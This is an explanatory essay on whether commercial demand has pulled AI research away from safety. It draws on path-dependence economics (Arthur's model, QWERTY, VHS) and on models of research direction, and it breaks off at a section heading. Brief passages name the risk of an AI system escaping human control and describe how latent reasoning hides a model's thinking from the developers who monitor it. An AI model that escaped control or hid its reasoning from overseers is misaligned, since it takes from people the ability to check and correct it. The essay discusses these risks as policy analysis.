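# Does commercial demand steer AI research away from safety?

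## The question and the terms it uses

Companies do most of the research on the most capable AI systems. They pay for it with money from customers and from investors who expect customers later, and "commercial demand" means whatever those two groups reward a company for producing. People in AI policy have long disputed whether this demand has drawn researchers away from work that would make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, and whether it has led the field to settle on kinds of system that are harder to make safe.

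People who have worked at AI companies disagree on this question. Jan Leike led work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On resigning in 2024, Leike wrote that safety had come to rank behind products, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate formerly at Google, that short-term profit drives the research for the companies' owners. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, sees safety as a commercial advantage. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she told students, according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine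 innovation with responsibility*, though she granted that the pace of releasing new models now causes some tension.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Leike was describing one company's priorities, while Amodei was describing what buyers ask for, and buyers can want safe products from a company that still spends too little on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a market in which one provider sells a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. In this model, the same demand can push the two kinds of company in opposite directions. Competition generally pushes the client firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider may spend too little because it does not collect the full value of the safety it pays for.

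### Three claims

Much of the argument comes from treating three separate claims as one:

1. Commercial demand reduces the amount of safety research.
2. Commercial demand shifts safety research towards topics that help to sell products.
3. Commercial demand fixes in place designs or training methods that are harder to align.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A company could triple its safety staff and assign all of them to stop a chatbot from insulting customers. Safety research would then have grown while its topics narrowed. Safety research could also flourish while the whole industry adopted a cheap design that made most safety methods ineffective.

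The claim about amount is the easiest to check, since people, papers and budgets can in principle be counted. On topics, Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that the commercial race favours an engaging user experience over wider effects on society. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) describe corporate research as skewed towards aligning and testing models before release, and away from problems such as bias that appear once people use them. They draw on the 2025 paper for this, so the two papers are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

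The claim about designs has the highest stakes. More money can help if demand has only left safety research underfunded, but it would come too late if demand has produced lock-in, a state in which one option has become too hard to abandon. This claim is also the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that some other design would have worked and been easier to align.

### Rate, direction and "away from"

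The rate of research is how much of it is done, and its direction is which questions it addresses. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) argues that industry's incentives can affect direction even outside companies, by influencing which questions seem worth pursuing and which answers bring grants and tenure.

The rate of research on a subject can rise while the direction of the field hardly changes. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used AI models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by subject. The number of papers on AI ethics, meaning harms to people and groups such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rose almost fourfold, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. But the conferences nearly tripled in size over the same years, and ethics stayed at between 5% and 7% of accepted papers. Someone who quotes only the rise in ethics papers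 will give the opposite account of the field from someone who quotes only their steady share.

"Away from" is also difficult because it requires a point of comparison. Leike compared OpenAI with its own past, while others compare research with an ideal. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority, and treats this as a sign of underinvestment. It may well be a sign of underinvestment, but it does not show that customers caused the shortfall.

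A claim about cause compares the actual course of research with one that did not happen, and the answer depends largely on which alternative is chosen. Critics of the companies rarely say which one they have in mind. If nobody had been able to sell AI products, there would have been far less money for AI, and safety researchers would have had weaker models to study and less reason to study them. Hinton, in the same interview with Rogelberg, said that researchers mostly chase problems that make them curious, such as getting a computer to recognise things in images. If that is right, a good part of the neglect would have happened without any customers. If the same industry had instead been strictly liable for the harm its products do, safety research might have been much larger.

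Growth in safety research therefore does not refute the claim that commercial demand has held it back, since it might have grown faster without that demand. The claim is not proved by safety having a small share of AI research, either.

### The technical terms

A neural network is a computer model made of many connected nodes arranged in layers. Training repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections until the network's outputs fit the examples. Engineers do not write the rules that the finished network follows, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that even developers often cannot predict how a model will behave.

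The transformer is the type of neural network behind most general-purpose AI today. A mechanism called attention lets it give more weight to the parts of its input that matter most for the next piece of output. Transformers keep improving as developers add data and computing power, which suits organisations with a lot of both.

A large language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, has learned from a very large body of text how to generate, translate or summarise language.

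Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues define it as a system's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and they add that the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Which people are meant matters for any argument about markets, because a system can do exactly what its buyer intends and still harm somebody else.

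Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common alignment method. People rate a model's outputs, or choose the better of two, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of outputs people rate highly. RLHF makes a model safer in some respects and also makes it a more pleasant product, so its popularity with companies is weak evidence of whether safety or commercial demand motivates them.

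The last pair of terms concerns how a model works through a hard problem. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains this in terms of depth, the amount of computation a model can do in a single step. A complex problem needs more computation than one step allows, so the model writes an intermediate result in ordinary language, takes that text back in as input, and continues from there. This is readable reasoning, which researchers call chain of thought. This text is an incomplete record of what happens inside the model, but developers can read it and sometimes catch misbehaviour that way.

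In latent reasoning, a model's intermediate steps stay in its internal numbers. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) points out that such models produce no reasoning text for a person to inspect. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that one written token, a word or a piece of a word, carries about 15 bits of information, while an internal state of 2,560 numbers carries about 40,960 bits, some 2,700 times as much. A model may not use all of that capacity, but the difference helps explain why an engineer might regard written reasoning as a bottleneck.

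A dispute in September 2026 made this a commercial question. The technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model Astra partly with "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more of its computation before it writes anything out. The technique saves computing power on each request, and Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, notes that many businesses were then complaining about the cost of the most advanced models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Hashim takes this to mean that Astra must still write out much of its reasoning. Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra than that competitors would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the reasoning at all. This is an example of the claim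 about designs, although the harm is so far only a forecast.

### Three meanings of safety

"Safety" can mean preventing catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. It can mean that the product reliably does what the customer paid for. It can also mean preventing harm to third parties, people who neither built nor bought the system.

Whether demand for a filter that removes toxic language moves research towards safety or away from it depends on what "safety" means. For a company that installs the filter on its chatbot or online forum, safety means reliability, and the filter provides it by keeping the product from embarrassing the company. The same filter harms some of the people whose words pass through it. Silva lists papers from several conferences which found that toxicity classifiers and similar measures harm minority users,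 especially speakers of African American English. For anyone worried about catastrophe, the filter is almost irrelevant.

The choice of definition also changes the statistics. Silva used a narrow definition centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk, and put reliability and ethics in separate classes. Safety in this sense grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026), which counts discrimination and hate speech among its safety topics, reports a share of about 12% in 2025, up from 9% in 2022. Some of the gap arises because *Brainrot* covers only papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. But safety's share rose only modestly in *Brainrot*, while it multiplied in Silva's count. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) uses a still broader definition in its review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search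 that ended in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which most customers would consider a matter of reliability.

Opinion also shifts with the wording. In the survey that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites, adding unfair or biased decisions to the examples of safety research did not change how many people wanted it to have higher priority, but fewer of them answered "much more".

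Demand clearly supports reliability, because buyers notice when it is missing. The case is weaker for the other two meanings of safety. A person whom a filter wrongly silences is not the customer, and a catastrophe would mostly harm people who are neither buyer nor seller. Bengio and colleagues say that developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. Amodei's remark that safety is good for business is therefore most convincing about reliability, although she used the word for everything from weapons to child safety. One objection in the discussion of the online essay *Want to win the AGI race?* is that companies which solve only the problems that keep them from profiting will end up with systems that merely appear safe. The reply there was that governments, the press and campaigners would make it nearly impossible to release a powerful model that was not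 aligned. This considerably weakens the case that commercial demand is enough, because it relies on pressure from outside the market.

### From university subject to industry

For most of the twentieth century, AI was mainly a university subject, and governments paid for much of it. Few AI researchers worked on neural networks until 2012, when Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto entered one in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against about 26% for the next best entry. The use of neural networks with many layers is called deep learning.

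Google bought DNNresearch, the Toronto group's small firm, in 2013, and Hinton joined Google. Newsio's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* (2025), a repost of a CNBC report, describes how Google, Meta and OpenAI attracted leading researchers with staff, computing power and the freedom to publish. A group at Google published the transformer in 2017. According to Chesterman and Loy, Google was spending $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory by 2021, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic AI research. They also report that many researchers moved to companies, and that industry was producing 90% of notable AI models by 2024.

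For much of that decade the laboratories had little to sell directly. They gained a mass product when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both began by promising to put safety and the public good first, but Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes those principles as giving way to competition for market share, including Pentagon contracts. By the autumn of 2026 business customers were pressing for cheaper models, and OpenAI was defending a design that made models cheaper to run. Yet in the same year Anthropic temporarily held back its most capable model over cybersecurity fears, as The Stanford Daily notes, and gave up early sales.

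## Path dependence theory and its critics

The claim that commercial demand has locked AI into designs that are hard to make safe is a version of an older argument in economics. In the 1980s a few economists argued that a market can settle on one technology because of who happened to buy first, and then stay with it even though another would have served people better. They called a process path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of early events and not only on the merits of the options. Critics replied that nobody had found a convincing case of a market staying with a mistake that people could have corrected. The two sides argued mostly about typewriters and video recorders, but their dispute bears directly on what someone must prove before saying that AI settled on the wrong designs.

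### Arthur's model of adoption

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the idea its standard mathematical form. In *Increasing Returns*, he recalls that four leading journals rejected his paper on it over six years before the Economic Journal published it in 1989. The first version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), opens with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for left or right. At first they use both sides of the road. Then one side gets ahead, perhaps because a dog ran out at the wrong moment, and every new driver has a good reason to join it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it would be a mistake to explain the win afterwards by saying that this side was better.

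Economists say a technology has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. This can happen because users benefit from being compatible, as drivers do, or because experience improves the technology, as it did with supersonic aircraft once they were flying. Hydroelectric power has decreasing returns because the good dam sites run out and each further dam costs more.

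In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old machines wear out. Each must choose immediately and can't switch later. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but each earlier adoption of a technology increases its value to the next adopter by a fixed amount. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can promote it or cut its price.

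Suppose that people who prefer B value A at 5 and B at 8, that people who prefer A have the reverse values, and that each earlier adoption adds 0.5. Write nA and nB for the number of earlier adoptions. Someone who prefers B gets 5 + 0.5nA from choosing A and 8 + 0.5nB from choosing B. A is the better choice for this person when

5 + 0.5nA > 8 + 0.5nB, or nA − nB > 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6.

The lead needed to overcome a preference is therefore the strength of the preference divided by the gain from each earlier adoption. Once A leads by more than 6, even people who prefer B choose A, and each of them increases the lead, so nobody chooses B from then on. The same happens in reverse if B leads by more than 6.

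Until one technology gets that far ahead, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead moves up or down by one with equal chance. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, uses this to work out the odds. When A leads by exactly 6, the two options tie for someone who prefers B. If people settle ties by taste, lock-in comes at a lead of 7 for either technology. Between those two ends, A's chance of winning is the average of its chances one step up and one step down, so it rises in 14 equal steps, from 0 when A is 7 behind to 1 when A is 7 ahead. A therefore wins with probability 7/14 from a level start, and with probability 10/14, or about 71%, from a lead of 3, which is ten steps above the losing end.

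Three extra early adopters are enough to give A those odds. Lock-in also comes early, after an average of 49 adoptions from a level start, even if millions of people buy later. Reversing it soon becomes expensive. When A leads by 7, a person who prefers B gains only 0.5 by choosing A, so a small subsidy for B would bring that person back. When A leads by 107, the gain is 50.5. Arthur concludes that the modest taxes and subsidies that can steer an ordinary market become ineffective after lock-in. With diminishing returns, lock-in does not occur, because the leading technology becomes less attractive and the market ends up evenly split regardless of the order in which adopters arrive.

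Arthur acknowledged limits to this result. The two technologies can share the market if both eventually stop improving with experience. Neither technology is better overall in this version of the model, since half the adopters prefer each. This version therefore shows that nobody can predict the winner, but not that the market can settle on a worse technology.

Arthur used a second example for that, and *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Puffert, reproduces its numbers. This time all adopters are alike. A is better at first, but B improves faster with use.

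| Earlier adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter can get a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. That makes A slightly better, so the next adopter chooses it too, and nobody ever adopts B. If payoffs rise once every ten adoptions, a hundred adopters of A receive 1,450 in total, whereas a hundred adopters of B would have received 1,750. The group ends up worse off even though each adopter chose sensibly. A wins on every run, so chance plays no part this time.

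The worry about AI designs resembles this second example more than the first, because a design that pays off immediately attracts money, which goes into improving it.

### The typewriter keyboard

Paul David, another economic historian, supplied the most famous real case in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which asked why computers have the keyboard of a nineteenth-century machine. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, had built a typewriter whose metal typebars struck the paper from underneath, where the typist could not see them. Bars that rose in quick succession jammed, and the machine then typed the same letter repeatedly until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams. Remington, the arms maker, took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. Their last changes put every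 letter of TYPE WRITER in the top row so that a salesman could type the name quickly.

The engineering reason for the QWERTY layout did not last. In the 1880s rival makers sold machines that had no typebars to jam, and some of these came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. QWERTY's lead was small, since American offices owned perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines when the decade began. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main rival makers started to offer QWERTY as well.

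David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which typists learned from the start on Remington's keyboard. Three conditions produced lock-in. The first was technical interrelatedness. A typewriter was of little use without somebody who knew its keyboard, so the choice of machine and the choice of training depended on each other. The second was system-wide economies of scale, because each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, and each typist who learned it gave offices more reason to buy the machine. The third was the high cost of reversal, particularly for typists. Manufacturers could rearrange keys more cheaply than typists could relearn, so they adapted their machines to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm.

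Besides explaining why QWERTY survived, David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a different layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. David's conclusion goes much further than the claim that history mattered, and it depends heavily on the Navy's figures.

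### The case against

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged those figures in 1990. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments behind the dramatic claims for Dvorak's keyboard were dubious, and that better experiments suggest retraining a QWERTY typist would never pay. The ergonomic studies they cited give Dvorak's layout an advantage of 2% to 6%. Donald Norman, a leading authority on ergonomics, puts it nearer 10%. Even at Norman's figure, there is no sign that offices are wasting money by keeping QWERTY.

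Liebowitz and Margolis did much less to undermine David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but, as Puffert points out, they produced no evidence that any of them did so in the years that mattered. The history of the keyboard may well have been path dependent, even though it is a poor example of an expensive error.

Video recorders were the other favourite example. Many people remember Sony's Betamax as the better machine that lost to JVC's VHS, and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* still lists VHS among the inferior technologies that won. Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the story in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* and found nearly the opposite.

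Betamax went on sale in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its rival, VHS, was technically very similar except for the cassette. Sony wanted a cassette the size of a paperback, which at first held an hour of tape. JVC made a larger one for VHS that held two hours, enough for a film. By the time RCA began selling VHS machines for $1,000 in the summer of 1977, they could record for four hours. Zenith cut the price of its Betamax machine to $996, but VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by more than two to one by the middle of 1979. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. *Consumer Reports* compared the picture quality of the two systems four times, preferring VHS twice and Betamax once, and finding no difference the other time.

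VHS, which had a feature buyers wanted, overcame Betamax's two-year lead. In Arthur's model, that lead was too small to lock in the market. Increasing returns still contributed to VHS's win. Puffert describes a 1992 study by Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing it. Arthur had said only that the market chose badly *if* Betamax was the better system.

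Liebowitz and Margolis drew a general lesson from the companies behind the two formats. Arthur's table assumes that nobody owns the technologies, but an owner of B could pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money later. Using the table's numbers, the owner would have to pay the first thirty adopters a little over 90 in total to make B worth more to them than the 10 each could get from A. The owner could then charge the next seventy up to 840 in all. An owner of A could offer subsidies too, but B creates more wealth in the end, so B's owner can afford to spend more. Liebowitz and Margolis compare the two owners to landlords in rival towns who offer low rents to the first firms to arrive, expecting to recover the money once the town fills up.

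Buyers can also look ahead. If they know that B will have a higher payoff once it is popular, and expect it to become popular, they will choose it from the start. For an inferior A to win, ordinary adopters must know only today's payoffs, while someone else knows that B is better but fails to profit from that knowledge. Liebowitz and Margolis think these conditions are unlikely to hold all at once. Arthur had stated most of these assumptions openly, so the remaining dispute is over how often real markets fit them.

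*More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) quotes a laboratory experiment in which volunteers chose between competing platforms. In sixty runs, they never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a large head start. This is decent evidence that people can coordinate to abandon a bad standard. But the experimenters had decided beforehand which platform was worse, and in a young industry people often don't know that.

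### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis also separated three claims that people make when they call something path dependent. The video recorder illustrates all of them.

In first-degree path dependence, early events decide the outcome, but nobody is worse off as a result. For example, suppose that VHS and Betamax were equally good and VHS won by luck.

In second-degree path dependence, people make a choice that is reasonable given what they know, but they may regret it later. The adoption of VHS would be an example if Betamax would have become the better system and nobody could have known this while VHS was taking over the market.

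Finally, suppose people could have known at the time that Betamax was better, and some workable arrangement would have got them to choose it. Or suppose everyone would gain by switching to it today, even after paying for the switch. Liebowitz and Margolis call this third-degree path dependence, a remediable error in which people pass over an option that is known, available and worth its cost. They argue that only this kind is a market failure, and in 1995 they said that nobody had yet documented a convincing example.

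They complain that writers tend to establish one of the weaker claims and let readers believe the strongest. This is a fair criticism of David's article. The story of the typing schools is persuasive, and it makes the Navy's unpersuasive figures seem more credible. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If research on transformers attracts more research on transformers, then history has mattered to the field, but it doesn't follow that a better design was available.

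### Who has to prove what

Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian who sided with the sceptics, asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to install a better keyboard. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, objects that this argument is circular because it treats firms' inaction as proof that there was nothing to correct, a standard by which no market could ever fail. He adds that the most profitable choice for one firm, given the position history has left it in, may differ from the path that would have been best for everyone.

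The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Liebowitz and Margolis hold that anyone who alleges a market failure must name a feasible alternative in the particular case, with benefits that exceed all its costs. David thinks that once a historian has shown that compatibility or learning drove the choice of a technology, the optimists must show that things turned out for the best. Economists' proof that competitive markets use resources efficiently doesn't apply in such cases, because it assumes away increasing returns of the kind that Arthur described.

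David is right that theory gives no reason to presume a good outcome in such a market, but that is not evidence of a bad one. Anyone who claims that AI research took the wrong path needs to support that claim with an argument, as does anyone who claims that the market led it to the best path.

David came to regard efficiency as a side issue. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defines path-dependent processes as those "unable to shake free of their history", and insists that such a process can end somewhere efficient. This is a retreat from "the wrong system", but it gives historians a clearer idea of what to look for. By the 1999 account, they can establish path dependence by finding a point where several lasting paths were open, and showing that the actual choice came about unintentionally, or for reasons that gave little weight to the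 consequences that concern people now.

A historical accident in this sense need not involve luck. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that people with a business strategy designed QWERTY deliberately and creatively. Even if they are right, Sholes and Remington were solving the problems of a typewriter business, and nobody considered the convenience of people using computers a century later. Commercial demand could produce accidents of this kind in AI. A company that picks a design because it is cheap to run also partly determines how easily people can supervise the system, even if nobody there considered supervision.

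### Is "remediable" a fair test?

Some of the disagreement over efficiency is about terminology. When switching would cost more than it gained, Liebowitz and Margolis say staying put is efficient. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an online reading guide, describes the same situation as stable but inefficient. Neither side thinks people in that situation should switch.

Deciding which obstacles to count as fixed costs matters more. Puffert's best example is the small coal wagon, which British railways kept until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Scott estimated that large modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% on the investment. The railways could not capture much of this gain because collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulation obliged the railways to carry these wagons or pay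 heavy compensation, and most of the savings would come only after a large share of the old wagons had gone. After the Second World War the state nationalised the railways and the mines, and the small wagons soon disappeared.

Whether that was a remediable error depends on which rules one treats as fixed. Under the old ownership rules, there was no profitable way to correct it. If Parliament could have changed those rules at a reasonable cost, there was one all along, but Scott did not estimate that cost. Puffert concludes that the test is useful for judging government policy but much less useful for understanding how an industry developed. Likewise, an AI company might have no profitable way to abandon a cheap design under present liability law, but have one under a stricter law. Anyone who applies the test to AI therefore has to say which laws they are treating as fixed.

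David also objects to measuring the loss only at the end of the process. An industry with an awkward technology keeps patching it because each patch is cheaper than starting again, but the costs add up. His example is the millennium bug, the old habit of storing years as two digits, which he expected to cost about $300 billion to fix. Someone assessing the loss after the repairs would see computers working well and overlook what the repairs had cost.

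Liebowitz and Margolis expect markets to correct large errors because the people who would gain from a better technology will pay to get it. That worked for VHS, whose makers could charge for longer recordings. But the owner of a safer AI design could not charge the third parties it protects, a problem that matters more for AI than it did for keyboards. In Arthur's table, subsidizing B works only if its owner can recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis define a remediable error by the total benefit to society of correcting it, so a neglected safe design could qualify under their definition, but their reasons for expecting such errors to be rare apply far less well to it.

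### What a claim of lock-in must show

Anyone who says that the market has locked AI into a harmful design must therefore first identify a feasible alternative. Somebody must be able to build it, and it must do enough of what people want from AI that they would use it. It can be unfinished, since option B in Arthur's table starts out far behind. The cost of switching also counts, including retraining engineers and replacing tools and chips that suit the existing design.

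The next requirement, evidence that the alternative was better, is harder to meet, because technologies improve with use and the losing one was not used enough to improve in the same way. Arthur's own example is the steam car. Petrol seems to have gained its decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead of the steam cars of the day. A 1970 study for NASA, the US space agency, concluded that engineers could design a steam car engine that weighed about the same as an ordinary one and cost no more in fuel. Liebowitz and Margolis reject this type of argument. They say that a similar claim about electric cars can be neither demonstrated nor refuted, because nobody knows what engineers would have learned from a century of work on the neglected option. Much the same problem applies to the claim that better nuclear reactors lost to an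 early favourite, and to the "hardware lottery", the idea that AI methods win when they happen to suit the available chips.

Liebowitz and Margolis probably go too far here. Nobody can rerun the twentieth century with steam cars, but researchers can build small versions of a neglected AI design and measure how fast it improves for a given amount of effort. Such a test can distinguish a design that is improving quickly from one that has stalled, though it can't show what the design would look like after ten years and billions of dollars.

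The payoffs in Arthur's tables measure what the adopter gets and leave out harm to third parties. Anyone who claims that one technology is "better" than another therefore also has to say whose benefit they are counting.

Whether an inefficiency could have been remedied also depends on when people could have known about it. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, to the track width of the coal tramways he knew near Newcastle, and over half of the world's railway routes now use that width. Many engineers today would prefer a wider track, but not enough to pay for the conversion. Puffert blames the resulting inefficiencies on the builders' natural inability to foresee how railways would develop, which makes the inefficiencies unfortunate but not remediable. Knowledge is also less useful when it comes late. In the worked example, a subsidy of just over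 0.5 would have reopened the contest at the moment of lock-in, but a hundred adoptions later the subsidy would have had to exceed 50.

Ignorance about which technology is better can itself result from a market failure, however. In a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan, each trial of a technology both improves it and teaches people how good it is. Someone in charge of the whole process would pay for trials of the less familiar option, because everyone can use the results. Separate firms, each concerned with its own returns, may stop those trials too soon. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this would be a market failure and that it could in principle be remedied. So if nobody knows today whether a safer AI design would work, it matters whether finding out was too expensive or no company had a reason to pay for it. Arthur's model doesn't address that question, because its adopters choose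 among technologies that already exist. Economists have built separate models of how competing laboratories choose what to investigate.

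## Economic models and natural experiments on where markets send research

A laboratory has to choose what to work on years before it has anything to sell, without knowing whether a competitor will finish first. Economists who model this choice agree that competing companies can do plenty of research and still work on the wrong problems. They disagree about why, which matters here because each explanation depends on an assumption that may not hold for AI.

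### Research with no customers yet

Until the early 2000s, nearly all research in the transport industry went into petrol vehicles, even though people expected a large future market for cars that ran on other energy sources. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) shows how sensible companies could concentrate their research this way.

The argument depends on the assumption that later inventors can build on a discovery without paying for it. A patent stops rivals from copying an invention, but they may sell a sufficiently different improvement on it, and the patent expires after twenty years. An inventor who improves a product that people already buy earns money before a rival improves on it, but if people won't want the product for another ten years, another company will probably have a better version before the inventor earns anything.

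A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose an improvement earns its inventor 1 in each period when customers buy that technology and nobody has overtaken the improvement. Everyone buys petrol cars in the first period. There is an even chance that they switch to electric cars in the second, and an 80% chance that somebody else overtakes the improvement before then. An improvement to petrol cars then earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 on average, and an improvement to electric cars earns 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But society still benefits from an improvement when somebody else builds on it, so the petrol improvement is worth at least 1.5 to society and the electric one at least 0.5. Petrol research is therefore worth about three times as much as electric research to society, but eleven times as much to the inventor.

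Acemoglu adds that differences among researchers partly correct this, because some are better at the neglected technology, some are more optimistic about it, and some just enjoy working on it. If Hinton is right that researchers mostly follow their curiosity, at least a few should work on something other than what currently sells.

Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, accepts the logic of Acemoglu's model but doubts that it explains the slow progress of electric cars. In the model, having many battery researchers discourages others from joining them, because each new battery will soon be out of date. Kortum suspects that having many researchers would instead attract more, since they would learn from one another, and that the field lacked a critical mass. Kortum acknowledges that this is a conjecture, but it matters for research on how to supervise AI systems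 more capable than any now on sale, which has no customers yet, much like the electric car in 1990. If Acemoglu is right, a funder could help by paying a few people to work on it, whereas if Kortum is right, a few people might achieve very little until there were enough of them.

Acemoglu also warns that finding several cases in which more variety would have been beneficial doesn't prove that more variety was a good choice given what was known at the time. This applies to every story about neglected technologies.

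### Racing and crowding

Bryan and Lemus (2017) describe two other distortions in *The direction of innovation*. Companies race to make easy inventions of lower value, and they take on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the benefit. The racing result depends on the assumption that a company ignores how its success changes the value of other companies' projects and their chances of success.

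*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) illustrates the race with a pandemic. A vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment drug is worth 6, but each is worth half as much once the other exists. Inventing the vaccine first yields a total of 10 + 3 = 13, and inventing the drug first yields 6 + 5 = 11, so everyone should start with the vaccine.

In another version of the example, the drug is twice as quick to find and waiting has no cost. If two companies work on the vaccine, each can expect 6.5, while one that switched to the drug would expect about 6.2, so both stay with the vaccine. If ten companies work on the vaccine, each can expect 1.30, while one that switched would expect 1.43. Switching is better here because a company in a crowded field will probably lose the race for the second invention, so it cares mostly about winning something first. With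 more than three companies, the efficient arrangement is no longer stable. More money for a field can therefore speed up its research while worsening its direction.

Bryan and colleagues tested this with a commercial database of drug projects from the first half of 2020. Vaccines made up 46% of new Covid-19 projects before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and 19% afterwards. Inexperienced newcomers explain only part of the fall, because the share choosing vaccines also fell, from 76% to 51%, among companies that had already worked on both vaccines and drugs for infectious diseases. The number of vaccine projects kept growing at about the same pace, but the number of other projects grew much faster.

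Bryan and colleagues estimate that a planner acting for society would have put 74% more companies to work on vaccines. This figure is less solid than the change in shares because it relies on past approval times to set how hard each kind of project was, and Covid-19 vaccines arrived far sooner than that history suggested. Most of the shortfall disappears in their calculation if companies earn the full social value of what they invent. Racing did some damage, but the larger problem was that a vaccine benefits many people who don't pay its maker.

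Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, reach a related result by assuming that the number of researchers is fixed, that nobody owns an unsolved problem, and that people working on the same problem partly duplicate each other's work. In their example, two researchers face two problems, worth 3 and 1. Each problem is solved with probability 3/8 if one researcher works on it and 1/2 if both do.

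If both researchers choose the valuable problem, their combined expected reward is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, or 0.75 each. But the second researcher raises the chance of success by only 1/8, which adds 0.375. The other 0.375 comes out of the colleague's expected reward. On the lesser problem, the second researcher would have added and earned 3/8 × 1 = 0.375. The two arrangements are therefore equally good for society, but both researchers will choose the valuable problem.

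With a second round of research, splitting up becomes better overall, because a valuable problem left unsolved in the first round can still be solved in the second. Splitting up raises the total from 2.50 to about 2.55. Each researcher still does better by crowding, expecting 1.25 instead of 0.90. The loss from crowding is tiny here, but in a version with many problems, where researchers can't move on after a discovery, the best allocation can produce about 20% more than the market does. Patents can't fix this, because they reward people who have solved a problem and don't ration access to unsolved ones.

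It is fair to assume a fixed supply of AI researchers over a year or two, when experienced people are scarce, but not over a decade, when universities can train more. More importantly, racing and crowding occur in these models even when customers pay the full value of every invention. Some misdirection in AI research could therefore come from competition itself and have little to do with what customers want. These models also don't imply that safety will always be neglected. If safety paid well, companies would crowd into whichever safety problems paid best.

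### Safety as a product

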